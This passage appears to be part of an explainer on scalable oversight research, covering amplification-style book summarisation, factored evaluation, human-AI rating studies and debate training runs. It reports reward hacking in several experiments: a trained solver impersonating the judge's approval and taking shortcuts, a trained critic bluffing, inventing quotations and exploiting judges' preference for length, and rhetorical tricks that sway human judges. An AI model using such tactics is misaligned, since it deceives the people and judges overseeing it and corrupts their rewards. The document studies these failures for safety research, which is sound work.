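Above the lowest level, a labeller read only the summaries that a model had written one level down, not the book itself. This put the labeller in H's position, with copies of M doing the reading, which makes this part of the training very close to approval-based amplification. Each summary was also scored separately, and no credit passed between levels, so the model couldn't gain by writing a misleading chapter summary that made the summary one level up easier to write.

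Two parts of amplification were missing. The program always split the text in the same way, so nobody had to think of good subquestions. The model also never learned to summarise a whole book in one step, because a book was far too long for it to read at once, so every new book still needed more than 200 separate summaries.

### What the ratings and the timings showed

The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which had been in the training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated each other's summaries and the models' out of seven. The best model scored six on just over 5 per cent of its summaries and five on just over 15 per cent. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes six as similar to the average human-written summary, so the model's summaries sometimes matched human ones but were clearly worse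 on average.

Among the largest models, those trained by reward did much better than those trained only by copying. The gap was smaller for models with 6 billion parameters. For example, the best summary of Barack Obama's memoir from copying suddenly introduces a woman called Laura who has breast cancer. The best summary from reward training reads smoothly and covers the presidency, but leaves out the childhood and marriage that the best human summary describes.

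These ratings don't show whether training by reward works better than training by copying, because the reward-trained models had learned from more human data. Wu and colleagues ran a fairer test on single passages. A model trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 written summaries. A model trained on 10,000 of each clearly beat one trained on 20,000 written summaries.

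The comparisons were also much cheaper to collect:

| What a labeller did | Average time |
|---|---|
| Read a passage and wrote a summary | about 6.5 minutes |
| Compared two summaries of a passage | about 1.8 minutes |
| Read a whole book and wrote a summary | over 13 hours |

Comparisons are quick partly because a labeller can read a passage once and then make three of them. At these speeds, 10,000 summaries and 10,000 comparisons take about 1,400 hours, and 20,000 summaries take about 2,200. The mixture took less time and gave better results, even though a comparison gives at most one bit of information and a written summary might give thousands. This is good evidence that judging work can be a more efficient use of people's time than producing it, at least once a model has learned the basics by copying.

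However, a passage is short enough for a labeller to read in full. Amplification is meant for cases where the labeller has to rely on M's summaries, and the comparison doesn't show whether training by reward still works better there.

### How errors moved up the tree

The whole-book summaries got lower ratings than the summaries at any single level, because errors from every level added up. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. Labellers were told to judge each summary against the text the model had been given, so a summary at the next level that repeated the proposal would look accurate, and the reward could not correct the error.

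Wu and colleagues thought it might have helped to let labellers consult the original book when the summaries were confusing. They didn't try this, because GPT-3 could process only a limited amount of text at once and because consulting the book would have made labelling harder. Some information would be lost even if every summary were accurate. A clue in a mystery novel may seem unimportant until the last chapter, and growing resentment between two characters may show only in details too small to include in any chapter summary.

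Training on the upper levels was also disappointing. Models trained only on the first group of passages, and on the one summary that joined them, did about as well as models trained on the whole tree. The last of the large whole-tree models was noticeably worse than the one before it. Labellers agreed less often when the summaries they were given were less coherent, which would have made the feedback at higher levels noisier. The team also suspected too little tuning, and couldn't rule out a bug or bad luck. More training on the passages did generally improve the summaries one level up.

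Reward training also had side effects. When the team continued training from an earlier reward-trained model, the model tended to write summaries that began by saying that a character "reflects", so they started each new round of reward training from the latest model trained by copying. They also told labellers to judge how good each summary was for its length, so that the model couldn't raise its score just by writing more.

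### Judging an argument one step at a time

The work on summarizing novels tested whether people can judge a summary with a model's help. Ought (2020) instead tested whether people can judge an argument by splitting it up. The study used film reviews by Roger Ebert and involved no model training. Someone who had read a review wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second reader added quotations that undermined the argument. Other people then judged one step each without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. If they found any step unconvincing, the claim counted as false. Ought calls this factored evaluation.

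The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements, with at least four people judging each step. Accuracy was 55 per cent when judges saw only the claim, 65 per cent when they also saw quotations, and 69 per cent when the argument had subclaims as well. Calling every claim false would have been right 51 per cent of the time. In the version with subclaims, the judges accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but they rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

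This is weak evidence for splitting up arguments. Ought chose how to combine the judgements after seeing the data, and three other ways of combining them gave accuracies of 55, 59 and 67 per cent. The results also don't show that adding subclaims helped, since the difference between 65 and 69 per cent could easily be due to chance. The same people wrote the claims and the arguments for them, and had been told to choose claims that suited arguments with this structure.

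The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats". The evidence that they were adults was scattered across the review, so no short quotation could refute the claim. In other cases, the argument lacked evidence it needed, but the second reader could only quote from the review and so could not point out the gap.

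Ought's judges also disagreed widely about the same step, even though the arguments were about a one-page film review. Such disagreement matters more as arguments get longer, because judges accept a true claim only if they accept every step. If they wrongly reject one sound step in ten, they reject about a third of true claims with four steps, and nearly nine in ten with 20. The theorems about debate can allow for some of this disagreement if debaters can predict it.

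### Does a model's help make people better judges?

Amplification works only if H with copies of M does better than M alone. The experiments on novels and film reviews did not test this directly. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) did, using questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. In its first study, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers, first alone and then after talking to GPT-3.5. They got about 56 per cent right alone and 71 per cent after the conversation. GPT-3.5 alone scored 75 per cent, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

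Half of the participants also read arguments the model had written for both answers. This didn't improve their accuracy overall, but it did help on the questions the model got wrong.

The second study gave people more time. Its 106 freelance participants saw GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested looking into. This reverses the roles in amplification, where H asks the subquestions and the model answers them. The list didn't help. The people who had it scored 73 per cent, the others scored 74, and GPT-4 alone scored 75. Experts thought only about 40 per cent of the suggested questions were likely to be useful. Ten other people who worked without AI help also scored 73 per cent.

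Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became surer of the conclusion whenever they found support for any part of the reasoning. In approval training, such an overseer would give some bad answers a higher score after checking them. Saunders's plan to check harder as training continues depends on extra effort reducing the overseer's errors, but in this study extra effort made people surer of some errors. However, the models were already old when the study appeared, and the participants weren't experts and couldn't question copies of the model.

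In an earlier, more encouraging study led by Samuel Bowman in 2022, people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have succeeded mostly by relying on their own answer when they knew it and trusting the model when they didn't. This strategy will stop working once models know nearly everything that people do.

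*Human-AI Complementarity* describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which people's judgments improved on an AI rater's accuracy. The task was to check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers for factual errors. The AI rater, which had a search engine, was right 87.7 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of people working without help was right 80.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave people only the 280 sentences on which the AI rater was least confident. The AI rater was right on 60.5 per cent of these and the people on 71.3 per cent. Using the people's answers for these sentences added about 30 correct answers and raised accuracy on the full set to 89.3 per cent.

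The researchers next tried different kinds of help on the hard sentences. Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. Showing only its search results and quotations from web pages helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this kind of help, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent.

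This supports the way amplification divides the work, with copies of M supplying facts and H drawing the conclusion. But the gain depended on knowing when to ask people. When people rated every sentence, even the people who had help did worse than the AI rater alone. The researchers also chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used for testing, which may have made the results look slightly better than they would on new sentences.

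The benefit of the help didn't last either. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, individuals without help scored 82.7 per cent, up from 75.1. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered people's scores. A developer who found a good way to help H early in training might have to keep changing it as both H and M improved.

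### Chains of overseers

Amplification repeats this step many times, with each generation of the model helping to train the next. A failure at any step could spoil everything after it, so even a good overseer at each step might not be enough. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely such a chain of steps is to succeed.

The researchers had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent. In the first, the opponent hid a fault in a computer program and the overseer inspected the code. In the second, villagers tried to work out which player was a secret killer, as in the party game Mafia. The third simulated an AI's attempt to escape from a company, and the fourth was a debate in front of a judge. The researchers measured each model's skill in each role with Elo ratings, as in chess, and compared it with the model's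 general ability. A player rated 400 points above another wins about ten games out of eleven.

A developer could have the overseer check a much stronger model directly, or check a slightly stronger model that then checks the next one, and so on. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. Suppose the target is 400 points more capable than the overseer, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill as overseer or opponent. The table shows the chance that every check succeeds if the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and if it gives the opponent a 200-point advantage instead.

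| Number of steps | Game favours the overseer | Game favours the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 56% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 52% | 0.1% |

A chain can therefore help when oversight is already the easier job, but makes things worse when it isn't. Engels and colleagues used the skill levels they had measured, and the best number of steps for each game, to calculate the chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 points stronger. It was 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for the hidden faults and 9.4 per cent for the escape. The debate figure is only slightly better than chance, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time.

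These are calculations from single games, since nobody ran a whole chain. They assume that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. The opponents were deceptive only because they were instructed to be. Recchia and colleagues add that the debate questions didn't get harder as the judges got better, so the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers. The overseers also worked without a human or copies of themselves. The results therefore estimate what amplification has to improve on, not how well it would do.

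### How close is today's AI-graded training?

Many developers now use one model to score the answers that another model learns from, which resembles approval-based amplification. The table compares the full method with the book experiment and with the simplest version of the Google DeepMind mathematics run described earlier.

| Training method | Who scores M's answer | Do copies of M help? | Does the help improve as M does? |
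|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-based amplification | H, or a model trained to predict H | Yes | Yes |
| Summarising books | A reward model trained on people's comparisons | Yes, above the lowest level | Yes, between rounds |
| AI-graded mathematics | A smaller model, voting eight times | No | No |

The main difference is that a typical AI grader reads the answer and scores it without consulting copies of M. Christiano and colleagues also used a model in place of H in 2018, but their predictor had learned how the overseer splits up questions, and it consulted copies of M before answering. Having a typical grader vote eight times averages out its random errors, but it doesn't help if the grader lacks a fact or always makes the same mistake. In the tram example, such a grader might score the warning about the unsurveyed ground highly every time, because it would never ask a copy of M to look for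 the drilling records.

H's helpers in amplification improve along with M, but the grader stays the same, so M may eventually learn to write answers that the grader can't judge. A developer could bring AI-graded training closer to amplification by letting the grader question copies of the current M before it scores an answer. The developer could also train the grader on records of people doing the same. Debate provides some of this help because the judge reads criticism written by a copy of the model.

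People still influence AI-graded training, but less directly. According to *Human-AI Complementarity*, developers use human input to train AI raters and human judgements to evaluate them. In Constitutional AI, people write the rules and a model applies them. This indirect influence may be enough for questions that have a right answer. It is less satisfactory for questions such as whether a two-year delay is worse than a large overspend, where amplification relies on H to make the value judgement each time. *Human-AI Complementarity* also argues for keeping people involved because AI raters might one day deliberately sabotage the ratings, and because people and models have different weaknesses, which makes it harder for a model in training to exploit both.

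## What happens when models are trained by debate?

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but for several years researchers mostly tested it on models that had never been trained to win debates, measuring whether a judge reached better verdicts after reading an argument. Training makes the judge's job harder, because the debaters keep changing until they find whatever wins.

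Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first clear gain in judge accuracy from training models to debate, after earlier attempts had failed. Two copies of a model argued for different answers to a question about a short story, and a judge that couldn't see the story picked the winner. Stories in this kind of test are 5,000 to 8,000 words long, and the debaters can show the judge verified quotations, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The experiment assigned each debater its answer, right or wrong, so it couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to choose better answers. Some of the gain may also have come from the debaters passing on what was in the story.

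In 2026 researchers began to train models by debate in which the models choose their own answers and the judge can read the whole question. Guan and Hou's small models barely learned anything, but larger models did learn.

### Google DeepMind's training run

In the debate version of their mathematics run, Kenton and colleagues trained the same Gemini model to play both sides. As Alice, it writes a solution, and as Bob, it writes a critique of that solution. The smaller judge, which stays fixed during training, reads both and then casts its eight votes on whether the final answer is right. Alice earns r, the share of votes that the answer is right, and Bob earns 1 − r.

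Both players can think privately at any length, and the judge sees only the text they publish. The researchers limited Bob's critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and reduced his reward more the further he exceeded the limit.

For each training example, the system picks a turn at random and plays the debate once up to that point. It then writes several versions of that turn, plays each one through to a verdict, and trains the model only on those versions. Since everything before the turn is the same, any difference in reward comes from the turn itself or from chance in what follows. About half of each batch trains Alice and the rest trains Bob.

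The judge could solve 66.7 per cent of the held-out problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook it, so for most of the run the judge was grading a model that was better at maths than it was. Kenton and colleagues chose this setup because they expect developers to use each generation of models to train the next. They compared debate with a run that had no Bob and with one that rewarded the model directly from the answer key.

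| Source of Alice's reward | Best accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The answer key | 77.3% |

Debate gained 2.1 of a possible 4.7 points, or 45 per cent. This small improvement comes from three runs without Bob, four with him and one with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9 per cent probability that debate's best accuracy is really higher, but they warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, when they mostly succeed or fail together.

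The runs differed more after accuracy peaked. Without Bob, accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising, but with Bob, accuracy stayed close to its best for the rest of training. The table compares each run at its peak, which can only be found with an answer key. A developer who needs a model as judge has no answer key and would probably train past the peak without noticing, so the table understates how useful debate would be to that developer.

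### Measuring how well the judge resists

Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The share of correct verdicts is a poor measure of this. If 70 of Alice's 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts everything gets 70 per cent of its verdicts right without having judged anything. They use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead:

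(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, respectively, and FP and TN are the same counts for wrong answers. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores about 0. In the invented example below, Alice's answers don't change but she gets better at persuading the judge to accept them.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
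|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 63 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 9 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Alice's average reward | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Correct verdicts | 84% | 71% |
| MCC | 0.61 | 0.15 |

In the real run without Bob, the judge's MCC fell steadily while Alice's reward rose. In the debate runs, the judge's MCC held up for much longer.

Debate was stable but took longer to reach its peak. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two players learning at once, and only half of each batch taught Alice to solve problems.

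To look for the cycles that Irving and colleagues worried about, Kenton and colleagues matched versions of Alice from different points in training against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later. Alice kept improving for roughly the first 40 per cent of training and Bob for the first 25 per cent. Each then levelled off, with no clear cycling.

### What Alice and Bob learned to do

Without Bob, Alice learned to impersonate the judge by adding comments to her solutions that read as if the judge, or Bob, had already approved them. About 90 per cent of her solutions contained such comments by 30 per cent of the way through training, and almost all did by 60 per cent. She also wrote in an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared problems to be flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and often just repeated her reasoning.

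A trick like this raises the reward on every problem, whereas a piece of mathematics helps only on some. Kenton and colleagues found a sign of this in the rewards. When the answer key set the reward, Alice did much better on the problems she had trained on than on new ones. When the judge set it, the difference was much smaller. With only a fifth of the training problems, performance on new problems fell a lot in the answer-key run and less in the judge-only run. They conclude that learning to convince a judge carries over to new questions more easily than learning to answer correctly. A developer therefore can't assume that a few hackable questions will do little harm.

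When Bob took part, Alice stopped impersonating the judge, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out steps she had actually skipped, which the judge found convincing. He also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles sometimes won him a vote or two but rarely a majority.

Early in training Bob often admitted that a solution was correct, but by the end he almost never did. This happened whether his prompt told him to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against Alice. The cause was his reward, 1 − r, which is zero when he agrees with a solution and the judge accepts it.

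Kenton and colleagues don't regard a dishonest Bob as a failure in itself. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues the case as hard as possible whatever the truth. A developer using the model would keep only Alice's first answer, so what Bob says matters only through its effect on what Alice learns. This reasoning holds as long as the judge can tell a good objection from a bad one. But the same model plays both parts, and nobody has measured whether learning to bluff as Bob affects how it behaves elsewhere.

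### Why Bob needs a word limit

In preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, Bob's critiques grew longer. The judge favoured length, so Bob was soon winning on almost every problem. Accuracy collapsed because when Bob wins whatever Alice writes, all her solutions earn the same reward, whether or not they are correct.

Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, one player will end up hacking the judge unless the developer restricts the players. Bob has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he writes, while she has to prepare for any objection he might raise. The word limits fixed the balance, but they are crude because they can stop Bob from explaining a subtle error in a long proof, which may take more than 150 words. At 150 words he was already using bold type and emphatic language, and he occasionally dominated, although Alice's accuracy held.

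Another experiment suggests that Bob's ability to persuade the judge limited debate more than his mathematical ability did. The team froze Alice and rewarded Bob using the answer key. Bob learned to say quite accurately whether Alice's answer was right, but he improved slowly when he had to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy for Bob to learn from, or too hard to change.

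Several simpler ideas failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking than scoring them one at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. Human raters find comparing easier than scoring, but an easier judgement isn't always a safer one. Making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy, which then fell faster. Neither allowing draws nor using a critic that didn't learn did better than having no critic.

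### A weaker judge and a third turn

The judge could solve two-thirds of the problems unaided, so it may not have needed Bob much. Kenton and colleagues therefore weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to under 50 words. Without Bob, Alice now hacked the judge very quickly. Adding Bob's critique helped, and adding a third turn, in which Alice answers the critique, helped more. With three turns, training with the weakened judge made Alice nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and two turns. The third turn had made no difference with the normal judge.

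The arguments themselves were not encouraging. Against the weakened judge, Bob bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or claiming that she had misread the problem. His valid criticisms were nearly always about copying mistakes. In her reply, Alice used capital letters and accused Bob in turn. Her reply still made the judge examine the mathematics more closely, perhaps because a reply to a bluff shows the judge where to check it.

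The team also told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and she reached about the same best accuracy as before. In one early solution she wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Solving the problem was evidently an easier way to win than defending a deliberate mistake. This is a mild test, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that has learned its own goal may not drop it as readily as a prompted model drops an instruction.

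### A run in which Bob deceived the judge

At about the same time, another team trained debaters on MATH, an older collection of competition problems, and got a less encouraging result. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model, and the judge was a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. Alice's accuracy rose to between that of a model trained on the judge's unaided verdicts and that of one trained on the answer key. But the judge got much worse. In the four-turn version, its verdicts got sharply worse after about 50 training steps because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

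Bob had learned to criticize every solution harshly. In the four-turn version, he often began by agreeing that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in his last turn, when Alice could no longer reply. The same tactics also worked on a stronger judge, but took longer.

Alice can improve under such a judge because training responds to differences in reward. Suppose half her solutions are right, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of the right ones and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.55, and a right solution earns 0.35 more than average. If Bob's criticism cuts these acceptance rates to 10 and 2 per cent, the average falls to 0.06 and a right solution earns only 0.04 more than average. Training still pushes towards right solutions, but about nine times more weakly.

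Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments to the difficulty of the problems. They say the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and the judge could already mark them, so the other team had to handicap its debaters by cutting their private reasoning to 768 tokens. DeepMind used harder problems and stronger models, and updated all of the model's parameters. In their view, DeepMind's Bob still had real criticism to learn.

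This is DeepMind's explanation, and nobody has tested it by changing one of these things at a time. It is also incomplete, since DeepMind's Bob came to dominate too when he could write as much as he liked. The other team's Bob had up to 768 tokens (more than 500 words) for each critique, while DeepMind's maximum was 150 words. That team blamed the rules, which always reward Bob for a rejection and give him the last word. Those rules also applied in DeepMind's two-turn debates, where the judge's accuracy didn't collapse, so the length of the critique seems a more likely cause. The MATH results come from a single random seed and runs of about 100 steps, too few to show whether accuracy would eventually have collapsed there as well.

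### Does a critique improve the reward itself?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a weak judge marks a stronger model's answers more accurately when it can read a critique. Training would need accurate marking, but the paper did not train any models. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles made of coloured grids. The judge always saw the problem and the proposed answer, and the critic chose whether to agree with the answer. In the comparison condition, the judge read the stronger model's defence of its answer but no critique.

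The judge's score is macro-F1, the average of how well it identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that accepts every answer when 70 per cent are right scores only 0.41 out of 1. The last column gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it had worked through the problem itself. The first figure is without a critic and the second is with one.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge did its own checking |
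|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (may be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (may be chance) | 67% → 53% |

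In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. Because these two failures occurred together both times, the experiment can't show which matters more, and it covered only five pairings. In June 2026 the team added mathematics problems and, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, described the condition more simply as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

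Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. These errors matter most for training because they teach the model to repeat the wrong answer, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. On the programming tasks, running a second model to defend the answer didn't match the gain from a critic, so the benefit came from the critic and not from more text.

Replies to the critique did not help the judge here. It gave the same verdict with and without them in 94 to 99 per cent of cases, whereas the third turn had clearly helped DeepMind's weakened judge. Training probably explains the difference. Elasky and colleagues used critics that had not been trained to win, and these mostly erred by failing to object. DeepMind's Bob had learned to invent objections, which gave Alice something to correct.

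Unlike H in Amp(M), the judge in these experiments could not consult independent copies of the model. Elasky and colleagues let the judge question the debaters between rounds in a preliminary test, and found no significant effect on accuracy. But debaters have an answer to defend, so we can learn little from this about helpers that have none. The team suggests that developers measure whether the critic outperforms the judge, and whether the judge checks the critic, before they rely on debate for rewards. A developer could do this on a small set of problems with known answers.

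### Choosing the best of many attempts

Training runs are expensive and hard to interpret, so the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper substitute. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 replies to every critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model then judged all the debates.

To imitate a critic trained to win, the researchers gave more weight to the critiques that hurt each solution most. To imitate a trained solver, they gave more weight to the solutions that did best against those critiques. They could vary the strength of either selection and see how often the chosen solution was correct. The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the 28 questions covered programming, grid puzzles and proofs in the computer language Lean.

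On the programming questions, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding a critique removed this effect, and adding a reply raised accuracy further. On the puzzles, selection by the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points, and a reply also helped. On the Lean proofs, the reply hurt, and giving the solver more time to think helped more than debate did.

Choosing the strongest critiques, however, made almost no difference compared with using an ordinary critic prompted to attack the solution. This result is relevant to the central idea of debate, that competition between two improving players keeps the solver honest. A follow-up to the study suggests that much of the benefit comes from averaging the judge's opinion over many critiques, which makes the scores less noisy.

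One of Arcadia's examples shows how a critique can win with a wrong calculation. A program used a formula for the average number of steps that a random walker needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a star with two arms of length one, the formula gives 6, but the true figure is 5. A weak critique also arrived at 6 and so found no fault in that case, and the judge put the solution's chance of being correct at 59 per cent. The strongest critique arrived at 4 and concluded that the formula was wrong, and the judge put the chance at zero. The judge was right to reject the solution but relied on a false calculation.

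In DeepMind's preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic, contrary to Arcadia's main result. Both results could hold if a solver needs time to learn how to get past a fixed critic. Arcadia's method, picking the best of ten or twenty attempts, finds only what the original model already writes occasionally. Over a long training run, a model can develop a habit it almost never showed at first and apply it to every question, as Alice did with her impersonations. Arcadia acknowledges this limit and plans to compare its method with full training runs.

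### People as judges

The judges in all these training runs were models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with 507 people, again without any training. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technical subjects, with three turns of at most 100 words for each side. Each judge chose an answer before and after the debate. By design, about half of the people started with a false belief about the general subject. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer.

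| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People judged more accurately after a debate, but not after hearing a lone advocate. Among the models, GPT-5.2 improved, Gemma got much worse, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt training that leaves people out. But the people began below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so they had far more errors to correct than models that were right 85 per cent of the time. After the debate, they were still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. Combining several people's votes, weighted by how sure each person was, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting the judges discuss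 the debate with one another first did not improve accuracy further.

Opus 4.5 hadn't been trained to win these debates. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, give some idea of what a trained debater might discover. They wrote debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Without changing the evidence, they rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, by adding length, jargon or faulty logic, or by fixing on an early impression. Across 369 judges, who read one debate each, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

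The size of any single trick's effect is uncertain. Estimates ranged from 7.1 points for faulty logic to 11.1 for extra length, and none was statistically significant by itself. The researchers also kept only the rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six model judges, so these examples were unusually effective. Training would select in a similar way, but over many more attempts and using the judge's own verdicts. The tricks work equally well whether the debater accuses the innocent suspect or the culprit, so they weaken the link between being right and winning.

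Training directly on human verdicts may not be practical. Kenton and colleagues note that one attempt at a long task can now run to millions of tokens, which nobody could read fast enough. They expect people to design the rules of the debate and audit the results, while models give the verdicts. A developer could also train the judge to predict what people would decide, as Irving and colleagues suggested, but the judge would then also learn to favor long arguments, as people do.

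### Questions without an answer key

All of these training runs used problems with known answers, so that the researchers could tell when the judge was being fooled, but debate is meant for problems whose answers aren't known. Results in mathematics may overstate how well debate works, because a judge can settle a dispute by checking the disputed step. An argument about whether a two-year delay to a tram line is worse than a large overspend has no such step. Kenton and colleagues expect a persuasive but unsound argument to be much harder to detect in disputes like this.

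Testing debate on mathematics may have made it look worse in one respect, because the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer. Even after Bob exposed a mistake, the judge might have had to solve the whole problem, which removed much of the benefit of having someone point to a single error. On a task where the judge evaluates the reasoning itself, such as a research plan, exposing the error could be enough to reach a verdict.

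Kenton and colleagues suggest extending the work by training small models on open-ended tasks and using the verdicts of a much stronger model, kept out of training, in place of the answer key. This would show whether debate brings a weak judge's verdicts closer to a strong judge's. It would not reveal errors that both judges share, such as a preference for confident prose. Finding those would require asking people who know the subject.
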